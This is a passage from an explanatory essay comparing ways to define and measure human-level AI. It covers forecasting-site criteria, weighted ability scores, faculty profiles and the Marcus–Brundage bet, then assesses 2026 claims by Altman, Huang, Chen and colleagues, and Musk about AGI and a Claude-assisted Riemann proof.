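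But the rule has a loophole. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, points out that a developer could give an existing model such as GPT-5 extra training on SAT problems, Winograd-type questions and the game. The result would be one system with one set of weights, and it could explain its answers, but it might be worse than before at everything else. Any published checklist has this weakness, because developers can see exactly what to train for.

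### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, on the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, gives its criteria. Again one system must meet all four, but this time the tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans;
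- control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- answer questions in many academic subjects, with at least 75 per cent right in every subject and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first attempt.

The model car takes this question beyond cognitive tasks, so a system could meet the working definition of human-level AI and still fail. The third item requires a minimum score in each subject as well as an average over all of them, so a system that scores very badly in law can't make up for it with a high score in chemistry.

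### Why the forecast moved later

When Metaculus users first considered the weaker question in early 2020, they expected such a system around 2050. By the time of The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, they had brought the date forward to January 2026. It then moved later again, although models kept improving. These are the median forecasts, the dates by which forecasters as a group saw an even chance:

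| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not given |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Some of this delay is automatic. People who think something could happen at any moment have to move their forecast later every month that it doesn't. In the nine months from late October 2025 to late July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved ten months later.

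The checklist probably explains some of the rest, because a system qualifies only when it meets the last criterion. Better programming and writing don't help a model get through *Montezuma's Revenge*, and companies have little commercial reason to demonstrate that their models can play it. The other column supports this explanation, because forecasters moved their date for general AI about eight months earlier over the same nine months, so they had not become more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

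The mood among forecasters changed more widely in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared the published AGI dates of well-known forecasters and found that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date that year. But everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, so mood is a poor explanation for the delay on Metaculus in 2026.

This is all inference, since forecasters don't have to give reasons. Metaculus lets users vote on what might change a date, but those votes may not explain the forecasts. In October 2025, one of the most popular suggestions was that an AI would become a student at an arts university in Vienna.

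By late October 2026, the weaker date had moved almost a year earlier, according to Metaculus. The forecast then put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may think a system has qualified without anyone demonstrating it. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

### A weighted score

A checklist gives no credit for partial success, so it can't show how close a failing system is to passing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each system a percentage score, measured against the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A score of 100 per cent means AGI.

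Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Their score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, and they chose equal weights to reward breadth.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
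| Reading and writing | From spelling to comprehension and composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
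| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Adding up the points is the same as taking the ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, of the system's domain scores, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, for example, raise its average despite its zero for storing new long-term memories. An employee with that profile would be excellent at calculus but wouldn't remember their colleagues from one day to the next.

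The *geometric mean* is less forgiving. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the shares of the available points that the system earned in the ten domains, it is

(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀)^(1/10).

A zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. The strictest rule is the *minimum*, which counts only the worst domain. The last column below shows what would happen if GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one more point |
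|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Domains with at least 9 points | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The geometric mean rightly penalizes a missing ability heavily, but it gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score even though GPT-5 is far better at almost everything on the list. A single mark then raises the score by 49 percentage points. The arithmetic mean is better for tracking progress but worse for deciding whether a system is ready to do an adult's work. How bad a zero is also depends on the product, because a harness that keeps notes can partly make up for a poor memory.

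The choice of weights matters less in this case. GPT-5 would score 61 per cent if the two long-term memory domains counted as one, and 52 per cent if memory storage counted double. The weights don't change what a system needs to pass, because it can average 100 per cent only by getting full marks in every domain. Every rule for combining scores gives the same result for a system with full marks, so the verdict is in effect a checklist, and the average matters only for systems that fall short.

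Common sense barely affects the total. It is one of five parts of general knowledge and carries 2 of the 100 points, both of which GPT-4 received. The sample questions are what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 could answer questions like these, yet it solved the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters only about half the time.

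Hendrycks and colleagues define common sense here as background knowledge. *Applying* that knowledge probably belongs under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero. This division is defensible, but anyone who sees only the total will learn very little about a system's common sense, because a system that lost both points for common sense could still score 98.

It is also unclear how a well-educated adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to test abilities that such people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few people know both. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. If educated adults averaged 85 per cent on the whole battery, a pass mark of 100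 would be higher than the human standard it is meant to represent.

The method describes what to test but has no fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This protects the score from saturation, but two assessors might choose different tests and give different marks. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent therefore describes a model from 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the score of the leading systems in late 2026.

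### Do human tests fit machines?

The main objection to this method is that a test validated on people may not measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists can use a short test because people who do well on it usually do well on many similar tasks. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory. A language model has the digits in the text in front of it, so the same exercise may show little more than that it can read its input. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence of how they will do on another than it would be for a person.

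Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they test many narrow abilities separately because a system might solve a broad task by using one ability to make up for lacking another. They also refer readers to published debates about the limits of the underlying theory. Testing abilities separately keeps strengths from hiding weaknesses, at least until the points are added up, but it doesn't show that each narrow test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

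Burnell and colleagues also start from research on human cognition, but concede that some aspects of human thinking will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have processes people lack. They describe their list of abilities as a practical starting point. Because it covers what a system can do, not how it does it, they don't have to show that a machine remembers or reasons as a person does. They would test each ability with several tasks in different formats and report how uncertain each result is, including doubts about construct validity.

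This reply is stronger because we can check part of it. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a significant weakness in any of their categories will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. If systems with low attention scores did everyday work as well as systems with high ones, the attention test would not measure anything useful in machines.

### A profile without a total

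Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. It has ten *faculties*, eight of them basic:

- *perception*, taking in information from the senses;
- *generation*, producing speech, text, movements or computer actions;
- *attention*, focusing on what matters;
- *learning*, gaining knowledge or skills from experience or instruction;
- *memory*, storing and retrieving information;
- *reasoning*, drawing valid conclusions;
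- *metacognition*, knowing and controlling one's own thinking;
- *executive functions*, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two faculties, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, require a system to use several of the basic ones together. Common sense is not a separate faculty.

The tester gives the same tasks to the system and to a large sample of adults, then calculates the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues distinguish three patterns. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny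 before drawing conclusions.

Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on learning. The system belongs in the first group despite its high average percentile of 88.5. A buyer can also see from the profile which weaknesses to worry about.

Requiring at least median performance on all ten faculties is a tougher standard than it seems. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. By this standard, most adults have a significant cognitive weakness. The first group also lumps together a system at the 49th percentile on one faculty and a system at the 1st, although coworkers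 would hardly notice a weakness at the 49th. A lower floor, such as the 10th percentile, would be closer to what people mean by a capable adult.

Random error makes it even harder to pass every test. If a system's true performance is slightly above the median on all ten tests, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of showing this, the system has only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of scoring above the median on every one, assuming independent errors.

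Even without an overall total, evaluators still have to combine results within each faculty, because each one has several tasks. The simplest method is to pool the scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model such as *item response theory*, which estimates how hard each task is and how able each test-taker is, might be more informative. They treat speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware, and they insist that a profile cannot replace testing a product on the work it will do.

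Their paper profiles only imaginary systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but the paper reports large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which they say they are working with academics to fill. Until then, testers can use the framework to present a verdict but not to reach one.

### A count of hard tasks

The last method counts successes on a list of demanding tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, used it for a bet on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They drew the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. Going by the order of their list, the groups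 are:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers |
| | Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
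| | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert |
| Most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help |
| | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help |
| | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help |
| | Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

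Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds Brundage would need about a 91 per cent (20/22) chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose the charity.

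Ten unrelated systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who have wide discretion and may take months. The judges can also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think it was feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This keeps a task from being counted as failed just because no company cared about it, which may be why the Atari game requirement on Metaculus is still unmet. But the judges must then rule on something they have not seen.

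The eight-of-ten rule sets a standard that almost no human could meet, because even a system that does all six of the easier tasks needs two of the four hardest. But a system could also win without being able to follow a film or understand a novel, the tasks closest to everyday common sense.

Marcus and Brundage say that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that fewer would be evidence against it. Readers who treat the bet as a definition of AGI will set the bar well above what a capable adult can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the bet's tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. It also says that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition but later shifted the debate to those tasks. The objection to the tasks is right, but the bet is ten months older than the definition, so Marcus did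 not invent it to escape a result he disliked.

The terms have also changed slightly since the bet. An amendment requires biographies and obituaries to match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, so writing them is no longer an ordinary adult's task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, a clarification limited the proofs to ones that rely on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, or close to what those libraries contain. It also set the passing mark at 20 successes out of 20 papers.

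In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning. If success on the six easier tasks were certain, and success on the four hardest were independent and equally likely, each of those four would have about a one in five chance. The forecast is old, and the newest models may have changed the odds.

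The bet is still open. In his September *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said its success on the ARC-AGI puzzles was not proof of AGI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The video-game task leaves much for the judges to decide. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game. Astra finished in about 24 hours, at a listed price of $571. But the game stayed paused while the model thought, and the software gave it the character's position. *Portal* came out in 2007, so solutions to its puzzles have been online for years. The run is good evidence that a general model can carry out a long plan in a 3D world, but weaker evidence that it can master almost any *new* game.

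### Choosing a rule

Averaging the results of these four methods would be a mistake because they measure different quantities. Aguilera Briones makes the same argument about three rival definitions of AGI. A tester has to choose one method, and should do so before seeing the scores.

How to combine the scores depends mainly on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In most office work it can to some extent, because people also rely on notes, software and colleagues. But almost no amount of legal knowledge makes up for a mistake like ordering canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, so common sense should have its own pass mark.

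The earlier sample definition, which required a system to match the median skilled adult on 180 of 200 sealed tasks, has a fault of this kind. If the tasks came from ten fields, with 20 in each, a system could fail every task in one field and still pass with 180. A fix modeled on the question-answering item in Metaculus's stricter question would keep the total of 180 and also require at least 15 out of 20 in every field. One of the fields would test common sense in unfamiliar situations. The tester would publish all ten results along with the verdict.

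Even then, a good system might fail by bad luck. If it had a 90 per cent chance of success on each task, independently of the others, it would still have about an 11 per cent chance of falling below 15 in at least one field. Using more tasks per field would reduce this risk. Allowing a second attempt with new tasks would too, as long as that rule is set before anyone knows which company will need it.

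## Checking claims that general intelligence has been reached

When company leaders say that AI has reached human level, they rarely publish test results to go with the claim. They are more likely to make it in an interview or a social media post, and headlines tend to drop the qualifications. Six questions help to establish how much such a claim means:

1. *Which definition is the speaker using?* It may be the speaker's own or an interviewer's, or there may be none.
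2. *Which system is the claim about?* Outsiders can test a released product but not an internal model. Some claims are about several systems at once, or about a person working with a model.
3. *What is the evidence, and who measured it?* A company's own figures are weaker evidence than an independent tester's.
4. *Does the evidence cover ordinary tasks as well as hard ones?* Someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly plan a birthday party, but a jagged system might not manage it.
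5. *What did the speaker say afterwards?* The correction may get much less attention than the claim.
6. *What does the speaker stand to gain?*

Independent evidence is more important when a claim comes from someone with a financial interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the claim false. People who deny that AGI has arrived can have interests too.

### Altman's "spiritual" statement

In a Forbes profile of February 2026, Sam Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He took most of it back a few days later, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman teases AGI declaration*. He said he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one.

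The quoted remarks contain no definition of AGI, no named system and no measurements. OpenAI's charter has a definition, but Altman did not claim that any model met it. Quoting only his first remark is misleading because he later withdrew it. His correction said that AGI still needed many breakthroughs, which implies that OpenAI had not built it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," but he did not offer a test either. *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* relays the quotation from a newsletter's account of the profile, so it is third-hand.

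Both men had something at stake. According to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, a reprint of the profile, Altman's predictions need to come true to justify OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking another $100 billion at the time, although Altman has no direct stake in the company. Nadella had a reason to prefer a later date because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were still due to end once AGI was reached.

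Altman has been inconsistent about the term "AGI" for some time. In January 2025 he claimed on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that at about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and that by that summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". He also once proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

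Altman is right that "AGI" is a sloppy term, but that is a reason to define it before claiming to have reached it. Moving on to superintelligence doesn't settle whether anyone has built AGI. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that would do better as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help. This at least specifies the comparison, though nobody is likely to run the test soon.

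### Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he thought AGI had been achieved, using a definition supplied by his interviewer. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether, within the next five to 20 years, an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). He then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion, "and you didn't say forever".

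Like Suleyman's proposal to have an AI turn $100,000 into $1 million, this definition has a clear pass mark but tests very little. Kahn notes that few AI researchers would accept it, because a successful business may not need the wide range of skills that most definitions require. Huang's reading makes the definition even easier to meet. A company's value is what investors will pay for it, so a business with one fashionable product could be worth a billion dollars for a month and then collapse.

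Huang did not point to any billion-dollar company that an AI had started and run, so his claim was a judgment about what AI could do, though he phrased it as something that had already happened.

Later in the podcast, Huang discussed OpenClaw agents, which can run on any of the leading companies' models, and put the odds of 100,000 of them building Nvidia at "zero percent". This doesn't contradict his claim that "we've achieved AGI", because Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, over 4,000 times as much as the company in Fridman's question, and he had been running it for 33 years. Nor is it good evidence against human-level AI, since hardly any capable adult could have built Nvidia. It does show that his claim fell far short of saying AI can do whatever the best people can.

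Huang has a financial interest, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips to train and run their models. He and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made further claims in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* makes the most careful case that general intelligence has been reached. *Nature* published it as a comment in February 2026. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests). Agüera y Arcas had reached a similar conclusion from the range of things language models can do.

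Their argument starts with what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't have to exceed human ability, since that would be superintelligence. Many qualities that people associate with human thinking also turn out to be inessential, as Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the comment. Nor do Chen and colleagues look for one decisive test. They consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, which they say is how people judge one another's intelligence:

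| Level | Evidence | Met by early 2026, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve | Not required |

The comment's answer to objections rests partly on whether the critic would apply the same standard to a person. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes the comment's call to "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases". This answers some common objections. Someone who says that a model isn't generally intelligent because it has never won a Nobel Prize would have to say the same of nearly everyone. Someone who objects that it doesn't think as people do would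 need to show that the difference matters to general intelligence.

But Davis's objection that exams take common sense for granted also applies to judging a machine by the same evidence as a person. We can assume that an olympiad medallist knows canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich. We can't assume this of a machine, so a fair comparison has to test it on things that nobody would bother to test in a medallist.

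The expert level also combines olympiad results, which are easy to verify, with "competent practical reasoning", which was much less well established in early 2026. In the month the comment appeared, most of the models in Opper's car wash test got the question wrong every time, and the best agent in the first freelance index had completed hardly any of the projects. Neither result refutes Chen and colleagues, because a few models always got the car wash question right and most capable adults couldn't do the freelance projects either. Still, practical reasoning was the part of their case that most needed careful measurement.

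The levels have no pass marks, so two people could disagree about what counts as "adequate" or "competent" without either being wrong. The comment argues well for a judgment, but a contract or a regulator would need something more exact.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, disputes some details of the argument but objects more to the question. It criticizes the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same thing. The difference matters in practice because a system can have general intelligence to some degree, as a child does, whereas companies and forecasters have used "AGI" for a threshold that triggers payments or settles bets. Readers could accept everything Chen and colleagues say about general intelligence and still deny that any system had crossed the AGI threshold.

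### What the critics think is missing

Other researchers think current systems lack abilities that any ordinary adult has. Burnell and colleagues say models can beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but trail far behind average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

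François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a different complaint. He thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by what it already knows. Each of his original puzzles shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the version he launched in March 2026, the solver has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal. Kahn wrote that month that the puzzles remained surprisingly difficult for the leading models. That may no longer be true, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded on them in September.

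These objections also need evidence. The claim about memory has a good deal of support, including the shop that kept bringing back its discounts, but the claim about social understanding has less. Burnell and colleagues reported social cognition as one of the gaps in existing tests, and when they published their framework, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for building tests of the five faculties where existing tests are weakest. A critic who says that models are socially inept is therefore relying partly on impressions, as enthusiasts do.

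Much of the disagreement is about whether "human-level" describes what a system can do today or how quickly it learns new tasks. A new employee may do a job worse than a model on Monday but better by Friday, after learning the customers' names. Evaluators could measure this kind of learning by giving a system and a group of adults the same unfamiliar job for a week, with the same notes and tools, and scoring them every day. A system that started well but never improved might satisfy Chen and colleagues, but it would not qualify as "Competent AGI", for which Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills.

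### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November claim was about superintelligence, and it followed a result that few people expected so soon. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function, the values at which it equals zero, are all complex numbers with real part ½, apart from the negative even integers. Mathematicians care about the hypothesis because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

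Elon Musk reacted two days later, writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. Musk was replying to a post about the hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not name a model or present specific evidence.

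The proof itself is in much better shape than the early headlines suggested, some of which called it unconfirmed. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. It ran to 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. The day after its release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof, on the basis of four checks:

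- *The statement is right.* Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib, and not an easier one with a similar name.
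- *Every step is valid.* Several checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

Using Lean to check a language model's work is not circular, because Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules and has nothing in common with the model, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A bug in one version of the checker is also unlikely to turn up in another.

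The evidence has since grown stronger. On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the work with various tools and got favourable results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's written account of the ideas runs to 265 pages and is incomplete. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Fields medallist James Maynard had said no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, and its president said that the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

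### Who or what proved it

None of the four checks shows how much of the work Claude did. The main evidence is Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the pair of them to the right situation in which to apply those ideas. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival company's work may also have helped.

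The "system" in this case was an expert mathematician working with an internal version of Claude, which outsiders cannot test. Alpöge is open about how much the model contributed, but he works for Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* notes that the company went public on the Nasdaq in the same week. Anthropic could resolve most of the doubt by letting independent mathematicians read the full record of the conversations.

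It would be surprising if the record showed that Claude had played a small part, since human mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years and Alpöge says that some of the mathematics went beyond what he knew. However, Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI. His manuscript is about 940 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, a person could have proved the hypothesis unaided.

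### From one proof to superintelligence

Musk gave no argument for his claim, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave one the same day. Wang regards the proof as the highest intellectual achievement ever. He reasons that a model capable of it has more raw intelligence than nearly every major human field demands, and lacks only specialised knowledge, context and know-how in other fields. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports this argument and, as its title indicates, that Meta's own models are behind.

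Wang assumes that difficulty has a single scale, the same for machines as for people. The tests of common sense give good reason to doubt this. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did much better on competition mathematics than on a simple puzzle about male and female friends. Newer models are far better at both, but the two abilities need not improve together. Wang also leaves out "context and know-how", which is a large omission because it includes much of what people mean by common sense.

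Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics, a model can try many approaches and discard the failures because a program like Lean can check whether an answer is right, but nobody can check a seating plan that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the same methods to work for anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI.

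The proof is strong evidence that mathematics is progressing faster than well-informed people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of 2026. But forecasters can be badly wrong about the date of a mathematical result and still be right about when AI will manage everyday tasks, such as organising a birthday party.

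Musk's later comments were a little more modest. In posts reproduced in am730's *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷* (2026), he wrote on 28 November that superintelligence and robots *will* vastly exceed all human activity. This is consistent with the claim that superintelligence has arrived only if "arrived" doesn't mean that machines already outdo people at everything. He gains less from this claim than Altman or Huang did from theirs, because the model belongs to a competitor, but his own companies still benefit if investors believe that AI is advancing this quickly. He has also set the bar low before, telling a court in 2024 that GPT-4 was AGI.

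### LeCun's argument from driving

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Musk within hours. He pointed out that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving (driving without human help in all conditions), even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies such as Musk's have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

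This is really two arguments. One is that AI cannot yet do some things that ordinary people can. The other is that it needs vastly more data to learn what it does learn, which would still be true if self-driving cars were perfect. Users of X made three replies, which NDTV (2026) collected:

- *The 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.* This is a fair correction to the 20 hours, since a learner driver already knows what a road is and that children run after balls. But it doesn't close the gap. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, which is a ten-thousandth of one billion.
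- *Superhuman self-driving cars already carry passengers.* Waymo's figures do show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, and level 5 is a harsh standard, because no 17-year-old can drive in all conditions either. However, the cars operate only in certain areas, and they sometimes ask remote staff for help.
- *People made the same kind of joke in 2024, when ChatGPT couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".* This is a good reason not to expect the gap to last. It isn't evidence that the gap has closed.

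The second question, which system the claim concerns, is a problem for both sides. Claude does not drive Waymo's cars, and the software that does cannot prove theorems. LeCun compares one system's mathematical result with the failings of others, while his critics defend that system by pointing to a different one. If "superintelligence" means a single system that beats people at everything, neither Claude nor Waymo's software qualifies. If it means all of AI combined, people still do a great deal that it cannot, especially manual work.

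LeCun's examples are also mostly physical, so they are much stronger evidence against superintelligence in every field than against human-level AI defined by cognitive tasks. A brilliant mathematician who can't drive is still a capable adult. LeCun also has a stake in the debate, since he left Meta to found a company pursuing a different approach to AI.

### The four claims compared

| | Altman, February 2026 | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Huang, March 2026 | Musk, November 2026 |
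|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None given | General intelligence by "reasonable standards", with three levels of evidence | An AI that can build a $1 billion company, however briefly | None given |
| System | None named | Leading language models as a group | None named | None named; the occasion was a proof by a mathematician with an internal version of Claude |
| Evidence and who measured it | None | Conversation, olympiads and expert problems, from many testers | No example of such a company | The proof, which independent groups have checked; Claude's share rests on Alpöge's account |
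| Ordinary tasks covered? | No | Partly, under "practical reasoning" | No | No |
| Said afterwards | "A spiritual statement, not a literal one" | No retraction found | Zero chance of 100,000 agents building Nvidia | Superintelligence and robots "will" exceed all human activity |
| Interest | OpenAI's valuation and fundraising | No obvious commercial one; all four hold university posts | Sales of Nvidia's chips | His own AI companies, though a rival made the model |
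| Standing of the claim | Withdrawn | Defensible, but without a pass mark | Unproven even by its own easy definition | Supported for one field, mathematics, and not for intelligence in general |

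## A worked case: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, both said that AGI was here. Their claims are better suited to a full assessment than Altman's or Musk's because they concern a named model that outsiders could test.

### What Brockman and Huang said

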